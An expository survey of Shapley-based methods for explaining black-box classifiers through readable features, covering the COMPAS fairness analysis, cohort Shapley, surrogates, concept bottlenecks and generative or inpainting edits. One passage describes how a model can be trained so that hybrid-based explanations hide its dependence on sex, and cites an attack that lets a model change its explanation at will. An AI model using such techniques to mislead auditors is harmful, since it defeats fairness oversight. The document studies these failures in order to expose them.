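COMPAS is a commercial tool that rates criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the journalist Julia Angwin and her colleagues obtained its scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that it was biased against Black people. Others disputed this, partly because the two sides used definitions of fairness that can't both hold when the groups reoffend at different rates. Race was not an input to the algorithm. The algorithm is also proprietary, so researchers can't run it on altered defendant data, but they can still use cohort Shapley because it needs only the scores.

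Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021), in *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*, analysed 5,278 Black and White defendants with five features: race, gender, age in three bands, prior arrests in five bands, and whether the charge was a felony. They counted a score in the upper six of ten risk levels as a prediction of reoffending. The method explains any number attached to a person, so they applied it to the outcomes and the prediction errors as well. These are the mean attributions for race, with the error figures from the 2023 version of the study:

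| Quantity explained | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted to reoffend (1 or 0) | +0.067 | −0.101 |
| Arrested again within two years (1 or 0) | +0.032 | −0.048 |
| Outcome minus prediction | −0.036 | +0.054 |

Race raised the predicted risk of every Black defendant and lowered that of every White defendant. Its average effect on predictions was about twice its effect on outcomes. To measure the uncertainty, Mase and colleagues recalculated the error attributions 1,000 times with random weights on the defendants. The mean effects stayed clearly below zero for Black defendants and above zero for White defendants, among both men and women.

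Summed over the five features, the published mean attributions are about +0.10 for Black defendants and −0.15 for White defendants, so the tool predicted reoffending about 25 percentage points more often for Black defendants. Of those points, 17 are attributed to race, 4 to prior arrests and 3 to age.

That doesn't show that COMPAS inferred anyone's race. Its developers trained it on more features than the five in the table, and any difference between the groups that the other four fail to capture will tend to be attributed to race. The age bands make this worse, because they treat a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age. Mase and colleagues warn that a missing variable could change the size or even the sign of the effects, and they draw no conclusion about whether COMPAS is fair. They also cite Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, who found no evidence that the scores depend on race except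 through age and criminal history.

### From tables to photographs and recordings

In the COMPAS study, race was not an input to the algorithm, and the analysts had no way to turn a change of race into a change of input. The same is true of an attribute such as "smiling" for an image classifier. To use cohort Shapley on the classifier, the analyst runs $h$ and $f$ once on each photograph in a collection and records its readable features and score in one row of a table. The value of the coalition "smiling" is then the average score of the photographs in which the detector found a smile. Mase and colleagues set out the method for tables, so extending it to images is an inference, but their formula needs no change.

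For recordings, the features would be numbers, such as an average heart rate, so the analyst would have to choose a tolerance, perhaps five beats per minute either way. The impossible pair of heart rates from earlier never occurs, because every cohort contains at least the recording being explained.

The same table can be reused for every later explanation. A collection of 10,000 photographs takes 10,000 runs of $f$ and $h$ in total, whereas Latent SHAP repeats its splicing for each new face. In the four-point example with smiles and hats, the cohort means equal the values from exact lookup, so cohort Shapley returns the exact attributions.

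Moving from tables to photographs changes the full coalition's value. When many photographs share all the listed features of the explained face, that value is their average score, not this face's score. The attributions then don't fully account for this face's score, and the gap depends on what the features omit.

### The evidence against hybrids

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) tested how hybrids affect explanations when the right answer is known. The data manifold is the set of realistic inputs, which usually fills only a small part of the space of possible inputs. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all 20 features were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the rest, the first five features were noisy readings of the opposite value, which made those points outliers. A model learned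 to identify the outliers without error.

A correct explanation of an outlier should give its five largest attributions to the first five features. With hybrids, a quarter of the explanations failed this test when the noise was lowest, and two thirds failed when it was highest. Conditional Shapley values failed far less often. Hybrids did worse because splicing two ordinary points often combines features equal to 0 with features equal to 1, which makes the result an outlier itself.

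The test suits the conditional method, because the reason for each prediction is a broken correlation. But a photograph classifier also depends on how pixels go together, so the example isn't far-fetched. Frye and colleagues also explained a network that recognizes handwritten digits. The attributions scattered across the image when they used hybrids, but followed the pen strokes when they used the conditional definition.

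Hybrids also make it possible to hide how a model behaves. Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when the person's sex was changed. The new network agreed with the old one on 98.5% of people. Its hybrid-based attribution for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero, while the conditional attributions stayed much as before. The zero is a poor guide for an auditor who wants to know whether the network treats men and women differently, though one could argue that it is right, since editing that column no longer changes the network's output. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes an attack by Slack and colleagues that goes further, in which a model that differs from the original only on unrealistic inputs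 lets the attacker change the explanation at will.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, adapted Kernel SHAP to the conditional definition. For each coalition they measure how far every training case $x^k$ lies from the explained case $x^*$ on the coalition's features alone, and convert the distance into a Gaussian weight $w_S$. The value is a weighted average over the training cases:

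$$v(S) = \frac{\sum_k w_S(x^*, x^k)\, f(x^k_{\bar S}, x^*_S)}{\sum_k w_S(x^*, x^k)}.$$

On simulated data with ten dependent features, standard Kernel SHAP had a mean absolute error of 1.182. This weighted average reduced the error to 0.307, and the best version, which switched to a Gaussian model of the features for larger coalitions, reduced it to 0.199. Since the "true" values in this test were conditional Shapley values, part of Kernel SHAP's error comes from estimating a different quantity. The choice of method can still reverse an explanation. In explaining predictions of mortgage default, Aas and colleagues found one customer for whom the same group of account features raised the risk most by their method and lowered it most by the standard one.

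Their formula still runs $f$ on hybrids, although these are milder because the features outside the coalition come from a similar case. When the feature map has no inverse, even a mild hybrid of readable features can't be converted into an input for $f$. Replacing $f(x^k_{\bar S}, x^*_S)$ with the real case's own output $f(x^k)$ avoids this problem and gives a smooth version of cohort Shapley that weights cases by similarity instead of fully including or excluding each one. This is the same kernel regression that Latent SHAP uses, except that it compares cases only on the features in the coalition and never has to predict the output for a hybrid.

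Latent SHAP, by Bitton and colleagues, fails the standard of Mase and colleagues twice, because it makes hybrids in both the raw inputs and the readable features. The raw hybrids do more harm, as $f_2$ shows. If its three variables serve as both the raw input and the readable features, and case 7 is impossible, the raw hybrids recreate case 7 and the model is run on it, so the false output of 1 enters the latent dataset. The feature hybrids also recreate case 7, but there Latent SHAP only averages known outputs, which are all 0 if they come from real cases. An analyst can therefore avoid the worse problem by dropping the raw hybrids and using more real photographs. The method would still estimate outputs for combinations that may not exist, but it would base those estimates only on real inputs.

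Realistic replacements can also mislead. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) examines a language model that classified the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. Random replacements for missing words led to misleading ranks for "plot" and "but", and in some runs so did replacements chosen to fit the rest of the sentence. A fitting replacement can raise a label's probability more than the original word does. The model gave the negative label a probability of 0.71 for "plot is fun but vague" and 0.82 for "script is fun but vague". This makes "plot" appear to lower the probability of the negative label, which it actually supports. The example is a single sentence, and Lu's reference ranking started from candidates that language researchers proposed, so it is weak evidence of how common or large the problem is.

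### When the cohorts run out

The main objection to cohort Shapley is that too few cases match, which is a problem for any conditional estimate. If each feature independently splits 1,000 photographs in half, a cohort that matches on ten features has about two members, one of which is the photograph being explained. Mase and colleagues acknowledge this but think an average over a handful of real cases is still much better than an output for an impossible one. Their COMPAS table avoids the problem because its five features allow only 120 combinations, with an average of 44 defendants per combination.

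Small cohorts also cause a bias, because the explained case always belongs to its own cohort. Suppose a face scores 0.95 against an average of 0.40, and the analyst describes it by twenty features set by coin flips, unrelated to the face or the score. Among 1,000 photographs, almost certainly no other matches on all twenty. The full coalition's value is then the face's own score, so the attributions to the twenty meaningless features total 0.55. The analyst sees no gap that would reveal the problem, because the attributions add up to the whole prediction. Leaving the explained case out of its cohorts would remove the bias, but some cohorts would then be empty.

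Aas and colleagues found the same limit. Their weighted average worked very well for coalitions of up to about three features, but their Gaussian models did better for larger ones. They note that very few researchers have tried to estimate a distribution conditional on more than three variables without assuming its form.

Wider definitions of similarity keep the cohorts larger, but the user must choose the definition, and that choice affects the answer. The user can require equal values, allow a fixed or proportional difference, or sort values into bands. With bands of ten beats per minute, heart rates of 90 and 99 match, but 99 and 100 don't. Mase and colleagues cite statistical studies in which using more than five or ten bands brought little further benefit. They defend leaving the choice to a person because, in a dispute about fairness, people will want to know whom the method compared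 them with, and a stated threshold tells them. That argument seems right for COMPAS, but choosing a threshold helps less with yes-or-no facial attributes, which have no close but unequal values for a wider threshold to include.

### Fitting a surrogate

A surrogate gets round the shortage of matches by learning from all the cases at once. Frye and colleagues trained one to estimate the conditional value function. During training they hide a random selection of each case's features, by setting them to a value that never occurs in the data, and a neural network $g$ learns to predict the explained model's output from the rest. It minimizes the squared error

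$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x) - g(x_S))^2\bigr],$$

and the function with the smallest such error is the conditional average itself. They checked this on survey data about drug use, with ten yes-or-no features, few enough to take the averages directly from matching cases. The lowest achievable error was 0.0436. The network reached 0.0441, against 0.0634 for hybrids. Replacing $x_S$ with $h_S(x)$ would give a version for readable features that needs no inverse. The analyst has to train a new network for every explained model, however.

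It is simpler still to ignore coalitions and fit a single linear regression of $f(x)$ on $h(x)$:

$$g(z) = w_0 + \sum_j w_j z_j.$$

The attribution of feature $j$ for a given face is $w_j(z_j - \bar z_j)$, where $\bar z_j$ is the feature's average. For the four-point example, least squares gives a weight of 0.55 for smiling and 0.25 for the hat, so a smiling face with a hat gets attributions of 0.275 and 0.125. The exact values, 0.2875 and 0.1375, are higher because a smile and a hat together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects, and a linear model can't represent that interaction.

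With 39 attributes, this model has only 40 numbers to estimate, and a few thousand photographs are enough for that unless some attributes nearly always occur together. It also treats unused features differently than cohort Shapley does. When fitted to the seven possible cases in the eight-row table, the regression recovers $f_1$ exactly, with a weight of zero for $x_3$. Both methods use the same real cases and predictions, but regression estimates the effect of $x_3$ with $x_1$ and $x_2$ held fixed. If the analyst left those two variables out, the weight for $x_3$ would again include some of their effect.

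An analyst can check how well a surrogate imitates $f$ by comparing their outputs on photographs not used to fit the surrogate. The same check would work for Latent SHAP's estimator.

Post-hoc concept bottleneck models are the best-known models of this general kind. An ordinary concept bottleneck model predicts readable concepts from the input, then predicts the label from those concepts alone, so its training data must include concept labels. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, add the bottleneck to an already trained network.

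1. For each concept, such as "stripes", collect 50 pairs of images with and without it, and record the network's embedding of each image (the list of numbers that an inner layer computes).
2. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The direction perpendicular to its boundary becomes the concept vector $c_i$.
3. Score any new image on the concept by projecting its embedding $e(x)$ onto that vector, which gives $\langle e(x), c_i\rangle / \lVert c_i\rVert^2$.
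4. Fit a sparse linear model that predicts the label from the concept scores. Its weights show how much each concept counts towards each label.

In classifying skin lesions, a model using eight concepts had an area under the ROC curve of 0.947, against 0.963 for the original network (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Its weights were consistent with medical knowledge, with irregular streaks counting towards malignancy and regular ones against it. On a second set of lesion images, the concept model scored 0.736 and the original 0.821, which is hard to reconcile with Yuksekgonul and colleagues' claim that the two match there. On everyday images in 100 categories, a model using 170 concepts was 52% accurate, against 70% for the original network.

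To explain a black box, an analyst would have to change two parts of the published method. First, the method reads the network's embeddings, which a black box doesn't reveal, so the concept scores must come from a separate feature map $h$. Second, it fits the last step to the true labels, and the analyst would have to fit it to the network's outputs instead. If a network mistakes a ruler in a photograph for a sign of cancer, an explanation should reveal that mistake, but a model fitted to the labels won't necessarily reproduce it. Similar accuracy doesn't imply similar answers either. On a ten-category image task, the original network was right 88.8% of the time and the bottleneck model 77.7%, so the two could disagree on as few as 11% of the images or as many as a third. *Concepts from Representations* (2026), a later method that rebuilds each embedding from a small set of concepts, still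 trains its last layer on the targets.

*SurroCBM* (2023) is closer to what is needed, because it trains a bottleneck model to imitate a black box's outputs and uses a decision tree to predict those outputs from concepts. But it discovers the concepts during training, and people have to work out afterwards what each one means. Someone who wants to know about smiles and earrings has to choose those features in advance, and the explanation then depends on how well the detectors recognize them. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shows that errors in the concept labels make a bottleneck model unfaithful only if they correlate with the network's internal features, because unrelated errors cancel out during training. "Faithful" here means faithful to the true concepts, so even a faithful bottleneck model may make different predictions from the network it is supposed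 to explain.

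## Producing or editing an input that has the wanted features

Cohort averages and surrogates summarize the explained model's outputs for real cases, so they can show how the scores of smiling people differ from those of other people. A more direct test is to remove the smile from one face, change nothing else, and run the classifier again. This works even for a face that resembles no other in the collection, but the explanation depends on how well the edited photograph is produced.

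### A generator in place of the inverse

de Mijolla, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Interpretable Model Explainability on High-Dimensional Data*, keep the structure of Kernel SHAP and put a generator $G$ where the formula needs $h^{-1}$. Their value function is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\bigl[f\bigl(G(z_S, z'_{\bar S})\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $z'$ holds the features of a random other case $x'$. For each draw, the software forms a hybrid as Kernel SHAP does, decodes it into an input and runs $f$ on it. A generator can therefore draw the faces that the analyst lacked in the earlier example with a smile and earrings.

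Because the inverse is only approximate, $G(h(x))$ is a redrawn version of the photograph. The attributions therefore add up to the redrawn face's score minus the average. Comparing $f(G(h(x)))$ with $f(x)$ shows how much the redrawing changed the score. An analyst can run $h$ on each generated input to check whether it has the requested features. This would expose impossible requests, such as the earlier pair of heart rates, because the generator would return a recording whose measured features couldn't match the request.

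This formula makes hybrids, which produced many wrong explanations in the data manifold study that Frye and de Mijolla also led. Here the hybrids are lists of features, and the generator turns each list into a nearly realistic photograph before $f$ runs on it. The combination of features can still be rare, because the formula draws the features outside the coalition independently of those in it.

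The framework works with any generator, and de Mijolla and colleagues tried three kinds. The simplest is the inverse Fourier transform, which is exact. They used it to compare an ordinary image classifier with one trained to resist adversarial examples, which are tiny changes to the pixels that mislead a model. The ordinary classifier depended on fine, high-frequency detail and the resistant one on coarse structure. When a change too small to see turned the ordinary classifier's answer from "horse" to "ship", they used the attributions to trace the mistake to the high frequencies. Frequencies suit this kind of comparison, but they can't describe features such as a smile.

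A disentangled autoencoder can come closer. An autoencoder has two networks: an encoder that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder that rebuilds the image from the list. In a disentangled autoencoder, training pushes each number to control one independent property of the image, such as an object's position or size. The encoder serves as $h$ and the decoder as $G$. In the unsupervised version, people find out what each number means by varying it and looking at the resulting images. A supervised version lets them choose some of the properties in advance by labelling images.

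The remaining option is image-to-image translation, in which a network takes a photograph and a list of attributes to change, and returns the altered photograph. The network doesn't have to rebuild a face from a handful of features, so it preserves most of the original.

### Sprites, digits and faces

To check the method against a known answer, de Mijolla and colleagues used dSprites, a set of synthetic pictures of simple white shapes. Five properties determine each picture: shape, size, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position. They explained a rule that sorts pictures into six classes by the number of white pixels in the top half. The explanations used an autoencoder that had learned its features without labels. Over the whole dataset, vertical position and size had large attributions and the other properties had very small ones, which fits the rule. For one large shape in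 the bottom half, the rule returned the class for no white pixels. Vertical position was the main reason, and size had a negative attribution because a large shape would usually put more white in the top half.

The result is encouraging but qualitative, because the published comparison is only with the pattern expected from the rule. The program that draws the sprites is available, so one could compute the exact attributions and measure the error.

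In a test with a second known rule, which detects whether a handwritten digit contains a closed loop, the digit's identity mattered most, as it should. But the autoencoder had not separated its features cleanly. The number that controlled stroke thickness also changed the size of the hole, and the one for writing style mixed sevens with nines. De Mijolla and colleagues acknowledge that such entanglement can cause "a small corruption of the explanation", but they don't measure how large the corruption is. Here, the attribution for thickness includes the hole's contribution, which could be most of the attribution because the rule is about holes.

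For faces, they trained a classifier on the "attractive" label in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. It agreed with the label on 78.7% of test photographs. They used a ready-made translation network to change the other attributes. Over the whole dataset, gender had the largest attribution, and age, eyeglasses and blond hair also mattered. Gender had such a large attribution because women in the dataset are more than twice as likely as men to have the "attractive" label. For one young man whom the model classified as unattractive, being male counted towards that classification and being young counted against it.

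The chart of attributions includes a bar marked "unlabelled" for all differences between photographs other than the listed attributes. The calculation treats the identity of the photograph as one more feature. If "unlabelled" is in the coalition, the network starts from the explained photograph and replaces the attributes outside the coalition with other people's. If it isn't, the network starts from someone else's photograph and gives that person the coalition's attributes. When every feature is in the coalition, the explained photograph stays the same, so the bars add up to the actual prediction minus the average, apart from small errors in the editing. For another man, whom the model classified as attractive, the unlabelled bar accounted for much of the prediction, which means that much of the reason lay outside the listed attributes, but the chart doesn't show what it was.

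As a sanity check, they explained a classifier for "mouth slightly open" and included that attribute in the list. It received most of the attribution.

Changing the "young" attribute of a face barely changed how the photograph looked but changed the classifier's score a lot. De Mijolla and colleagues ran the classifier on a series of faces with more or less of this change, saw the scores move accordingly, and concluded that the classifier had found a genuine pattern. This shows only that the classifier responds to the edit, not that it responds to age. A translation network may leave faint traces in the pixels, and image classifiers are known to react strongly to changes nobody can see. Running the same classifier on the same edited faces can't distinguish a response to age from a response to those traces. A second, unrelated editing network would be a better test, since it would probably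 leave different traces.

### Starting from a change in the output

In *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) work in the opposite direction, changing the output first and then looking at which features changed.

1. Find the code from which StyleGAN3, a face generator, best reproduces the photograph.
2. Adjust the code in small steps, each in the direction that moves the classifier's output fastest, until the output reaches a target. For a face that scores below 0.5 the target is 0.75, and otherwise it is 0.25.
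3. Decode the final code into a new photograph $x'$.
4. Run a detector $h_a$ for each attribute $a$ on both photographs. The attribute's score is $h_a(x') - h_a(x)$, which they divide by the attribute's range if it is numerical.

Searching over the generator's codes needs $h$ only in the forward direction and makes no hybrids, but it needs the gradient of $f$, which a service that returns only scores doesn't provide. Changing pixels directly in the same way would produce an adversarial example with no visible difference from the original. Restricting the search to the generator's codes is meant to keep the result a plausible face.

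The scores also differ from Shapley values in that they measure how much each feature changed along the way, not how much of the change in output it caused. If the generator tends to add earrings whenever it adds lipstick, both features get a high score even when earrings don't affect the classifier's output.

Across 100 faces per classifier, makeup, lipstick and arched eyebrows stood out for youth, attractiveness and femininity. Goldwasser and Hooker report that some faces came out of the first step with a different profile, different eyes or different hair, so the explanation was for a slightly different person from the one in the photograph. In one explanation of the gender classifier, the new photograph had visibly shorter hair, but no score reflected this because CelebA has no label for hair length. The closest available label, "wavy hair", appeared among the top features instead.

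Methods that discover their own features can also miss some. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) criticizes StylEx, which varies a face generator's internal settings one at a time, for finding only a limited range of attributes. The paper uses text-to-image models to find more.

### Adding the lost information back

A feature map with no inverse becomes invertible if we also keep the information it discards. In the earlier recording, the heart beats at 60 beats per minute in the first half and 80 in the second. The average rate of 70 and the increase of 20 between the halves together determine both rates exactly.

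Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, apply this idea to a hidden layer of a neural network. They train a second network $T$ that converts the layer's activations $a$ into groups of numbers,

$$T(a) = (z_1, \dots, z_K, u).$$

Each $z_k$ stands for one readable concept, and the residual $u$ holds everything else. Every operation in $T$ is reversible, so $T^{-1}$ recovers the activations exactly. This requires the output of $T$ to contain as many numbers as the layer.

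To give the groups their meanings, the training uses pairs of images that share a concept, such as two animals of the same species. For a pair that shares concept $k$, the model assumes

$$z_k^{(2)} \sim \mathcal N\bigl(\sigma z_k^{(1)},\, (1-\sigma^2)I\bigr),$$

with $\sigma$ between 0 and 1, while all the other groups, including the residual, are independent between the two images. Training adjusts $T$ to make the observed pairs as probable as possible under this assumption. Whatever the two images have in common therefore ends up in $z_k$.

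They tested the network on a classifier of handwritten digits in random colours. Of the 64 numbers in the layer, 22 went to the digit, 11 to the colour and 31 to the residual. They then varied one group at random, converted the result back and ran the rest of the classifier. Varying the colour hardly affected the answers and varying the digit changed them, as expected of a classifier that is about 97% accurate whatever the colour.

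This edits the classifier's activations and so requires access to its internals. Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, go all the way back to images. They start from a representation $z$ that has discarded part of the image, and train an autoencoder whose code $a$ keeps nearly all of it. A further invertible network $t$ extracts from the code what $z$ lacks, so that

$$u = t(a \mid z), \qquad a = t^{-1}(u \mid z),$$

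and training makes $u$ follow a standard normal distribution, independent of $z$. In their experiments $z$ is a layer of a network, but nothing in the construction requires this. An analyst could use a list of attributes from detectors instead.

An explanation can use $u$ in either of two ways. Drawing it at random produces many different faces with the same features, and the average score

$$\mathbb{E}_{u}\bigl[f\bigl(G(t^{-1}(u \mid z))\bigr)\bigr]$$

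is, if the networks are accurate, the average output over inputs with features $z$. Latent SHAP estimates nearly the same quantity by regression. Keeping $u$ at the explained face's own value and changing only $z$ redraws this particular person with a different feature. Regression can't do that, because it never represents anything about the person beyond the list.

Rombach and colleagues used such edits to study FaceNet, a face-recognition network that places photographs of the same person close together. They replaced one attribute at a time with the same attribute from another photograph, decoded the result and measured how far FaceNet's output moved. It moved most for gender and glasses, and less for hair colour, beard, age and smile. They conclude that FaceNet may fail to recognize people who have put on glasses.

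An exact inverse doesn't make the explanation complete, because the reader now has to interpret $u$, which was almost half of the numbers in the digit classifier. How one encodes the lost information also affects the attributions of the readable features, as the heart recording shows. Let the model's output be the absolute difference between the rates in the two halves, which is 20, and let the reference be a recording with a steady rate of 60.

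| Number kept alongside the average | Attribution of the average rate | Attribution of the extra number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference between the halves | 0 | 20 |
| Rate in the first half | 20 | 0 |

In the first row, raising the average from 60 to 70 while holding the difference at 0 gives a steady 70, so the output stays at 0. In the second row, raising the average by the same amount while holding the first half at 60 raises the second half to 80, which makes the recording irregular. Both versions are exactly invertible, but raising the average heart rate changes the output only in the second.

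Requiring $u$ to be independent of $z$ rules out the second row if the two halves vary equally in the population, because the average is then uncorrelated with the difference but correlated with the first half. Many different codes can still follow the same distribution and be independent of $z$, and they may imply different pictures of how one person would look with a smile. The average over $u$ is the same for all of them.

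### Hiding a feature in a real photograph

Direct editing needs no inverse, because the feature map only has to find the feature in a photograph before a simple operation hides it. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a method.

1. Write the feature as a phrase, such as "photo of a person smiling", and convert it into a vector with SigLIP, a model that places pictures and matching captions close together. Subtract the average vector of many unrelated words, and adjust the vectors of different features so that they don't overlap.
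2. From a collection of photographs, select the 50 whose vectors are most similar to the feature's.
3. Divide each photograph into square patches, score every patch against the feature's vector, and mark those that score more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. This selects about 7% of the patches.
4. Cover the marked patches in seven ways, among them a blur, solid black, solid white, noise and a change of hue. Keep the version whose change from the original, as SigLIP represents it, best matches the feature.
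5. Run $f$ on the original $x$ and the covered version $\tilde x$. The attribution is $f(x) - f(\tilde x)$.
6. For an overall score, average the attributions of the 50 photographs and divide by their standard deviation.

The fourth step partly answers Sokol and Flach's objection that a poor choice of fill can leave the feature visible. But covering the mouth still doesn't produce an unsmiling face. The covering itself may also affect the classifier's output. Covering the same number of random patches in the same way would show how much of the drop comes from this effect.

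The sixth step is meant to reduce the scores of features that SigLIP locates badly, but it also makes the ranking depend on how consistent a feature's effect is as well as how large it is. A feature that lowers the output by 0.02 on average with a standard deviation of 0.01 gets a score of 2. One that lowers it by 0.20 on average with a standard deviation of 0.20 gets a score of 1, although its average effect is ten times as large.

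The method needs only outputs, so it also works on models that don't output a class. Tokas and colleagues applied it to ten image-captioning models and measured how hiding an object changed the balance between words such as "he" and words such as "she". Ties were among the 20 most male-leaning of 79 objects in nine of the models, and cakes were among the 20 most female-leaning in seven.

### The comparison with TCAV and bottleneck models

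Tokas and colleagues compared their method with two older ones. The first, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), finds the direction in a network's inner layer that separates images with a concept from images without it, then measures how sensitive the output is to a small step in that direction. The second was the post-hoc concept bottleneck model, which they used as a surrogate that imitates the classifier. They tested three versions of it, each with a different image encoder.

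To get the reference scores on CelebA, they used existing outlines to black out each facial feature in 100 photographs that show it, then averaged the drop in the classifier's output. They did this for 26 features and two classes, "attractive" and "male". On COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes, they used 103 concepts and 20 classes, with outlines drawn by software. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's scores and the reference scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Each range covers three classifiers.

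| Method | CelebA | COCO-Stuff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hide and Seek | 0.42 to 0.62 | 0.26 to 0.34 |
| TCAV | 0.19 to 0.32 | 0.03 to 0.12 |
| Bottleneck surrogates | 0.14 to 0.29 | 0.02 to 0.21 |

Hide and Seek came first for all six combinations of classifier and dataset, but its lead varied. On one of the CelebA classifiers, it scored 0.42 and the best surrogate scored 0.29. With only 52 pairs of feature and class, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.14, which is about as large as that gap.

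A larger problem is that the reference answer comes from covering parts of photographs, which is also how Hide and Seek works. TCAV and the surrogates measure other things, so some of their disagreement with the reference is not error. Hide and Seek and the reference both hide a feature and record the drop, yet they agree only moderately on faces and weakly on scenes. The result must therefore depend a good deal on which pixels are hidden, how they are filled and which photographs are used. It also depends on the feature map. Replacing SigLIP with CLIP under the same settings lowered the correlation for one CelebA classifier from 0.62 to 0.24.

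Tokas and colleagues anticipated the objection about the reference and ran a test that doesn't use it. They added a coloured block to some of the training images, with a different colour for each class, and trained eleven classifiers with the block in 0% to 100% of the images, in steps of 10%. A classifier can rely more on the block, and less on smiles or hair, when the block appears more often. The average size of the attributions for real features should therefore fall as the classifier's accuracy on images without the block falls. For Hide and Seek, the correlation between attribution size and accuracy was 0.85 on faces and 0.82 on scenes. For TCAV, it was 0.27 and −0.42, neither distinguishable from chance. For the three surrogates, it ranged from −0.84 to 0.71 on faces and was always negative on scenes.

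This is better evidence than the main comparison, because the experimenters controlled what the classifiers could learn. However, it tests only the average size of the attributions, so a method that ranked the features in the wrong order could still pass.

### Removing one thing at a time

*OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) uses a more natural edit than covering patches and needs no list of features from the analyst. A language model that can read images proposes concepts for each photograph, such as "beak" or "feathers". A segmentation model outlines each concept, and an inpainting model removes it and fills the hole to match its surroundings. The attribution is again the drop in the classifier's confidence.

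Russo and colleagues compared OCCAM with CE-FAM, a method that uses the network's internals to locate concepts, on 15,380 images. OCCAM found usable regions in 99.6% of images and CE-FAM in 82.0%. For one of the three classifiers, removing the most important concept cut the confidence by 94% on average with OCCAM's regions and by 84% with CE-FAM's. The other two classifiers gave similar results. But a bigger drop isn't always a better explanation. In the paper's example for the class "macaw", the concepts with the largest effects include "macaw", "parrot" and "avian". Removing those removes the bird, so a large drop in confidence is expected.

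To rule out artefacts from the inpainting, they report a very small Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how much two collections of images differ. The small distance is reassuring about the collection as a whole, but less so about any single edit, because most of each picture is usually untouched.

OCCAM and Hide and Seek both remove one feature from an otherwise complete photograph. In Shapley terms, the resulting change in the classifier's output is the feature's contribution when it is added last, $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$. This measure is misleading when features carry overlapping information. Suppose a classifier returns 0.9 or 0.3 depending on lipstick and eye makeup, and the explained face has both.

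| The classifier returns 0.9 if it finds | Drop from hiding lipstick | Drop from hiding eye makeup | Shapley value of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| either of them | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| both of them | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

With the first rule, removing one feature at a time suggests that neither matters. The same effect may explain OCCAM's conclusion that the classifier doesn't depend much on a macaw's beak or eye, since much of the bird remains without them. An analyst could hide features in groups and apply the Shapley formula to the results, but ten features would take 1,024 edits per photograph.

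Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, look for the smallest sets of concepts whose joint removal changes the network's prediction. They erase the concepts from the network's internal representation, so they don't have to edit the image, but they need access to the network. One of their search procedures found about 1,600 such sets per image for images that a classifier correctly labelled as cars, so they report the sets that recur most often across many images.

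### Edits that miss, and edits that do too much

Tokas and colleagues state that their method works only for features located in a particular part of the image, not for features such as lighting or happiness. Age and gender are spread over the whole face, and an irregular rhythm is spread over the whole recording. Automatic segmentation can hide this limit. OCCAM lists "youth" among the concepts that matter to one model for the class "volleyball", but the region it removed was presumably the young players.

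Several features can also occupy the same region of an image. Covering the hair removes "blond", "wavy" and "long" together, so we can't tell from the drop in the model's output which one mattered. Covering the mouth likewise removes both a smile and lipstick. Inpainting could be even less suitable for expressions, because a model that reconstructs a mouth from the surrounding face may well draw another smile.

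A classifier may give a high score partly because a face has no glasses, but covering part of the image can't test this, since there is nothing to cover. *What is Missing?* (2026) shows that networks do use absent features in this way and that standard attribution methods mostly overlook them. It proposes measuring how the feature lowers the class score in images that contain it. A generator can test absence more directly by adding glasses to the face.

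Generators and editing networks can handle features that have no specific location in the input, but they tend to also change other features that accompany the wanted one in their training data. When Esser and colleagues increased the beard in four CelebA faces, three of the faces also changed gender. An attribution for "beard" from those pictures would include the effect of gender, which was the largest effect in the attractiveness classifier.

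People can check the edits by eye. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) used a text-guided diffusion model to change the apparent sex of people in two collections of face images, and five annotators marked each result as correct or incorrect. Checking by eye is practical for one attribute and a fixed set of test images, but not for Shapley values, for which de Mijolla and colleagues used 5,000 random samples per attribution.

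The annotators also need a rule for what counts as a correct edit. The study defines it as one that leaves everything the edited attribute doesn't cause the same, so changing a person's sex may remove a beard, but adding or removing a beard must not change the person's sex. Someone has to decide which attributes cause which, and *Causal-Adapter* (2025), a method for controlling such edits in diffusion models, warns that the assumed causal graph may be wrong or unavailable.

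*Causal-Adapter* presents a picture of a woman with a beard as evidence that its method can separate beard from gender. The edit is ideal for attribution because it changes only the beard. But such faces are rare in the training data, so Mase and colleagues would distrust the classifier's output. A more typical bearded face would avoid this problem, but it would require changing the gender too.

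## What the interpretable features leave out

Two photographs can match on every listed attribute and still get different scores. Attributions to those attributes can't account for the difference, however well an analyst estimates the missing outputs. The amount left unexplained depends on both the model and the features, and changing the attribution method doesn't reduce it.

### When the features are sufficient

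The interpretable features are sufficient for a model if they contain everything its output depends on. In symbols, some function $g$ satisfies

$$f(x) = g(h(x)) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

Such a $g$ exists exactly when inputs with equal features always get equal outputs. If $g$ exists, it computes the output from the features alone, so equal features give equal outputs. Conversely, if the condition holds, we can define $g(z)$ as the output that all inputs with features $z$ share.

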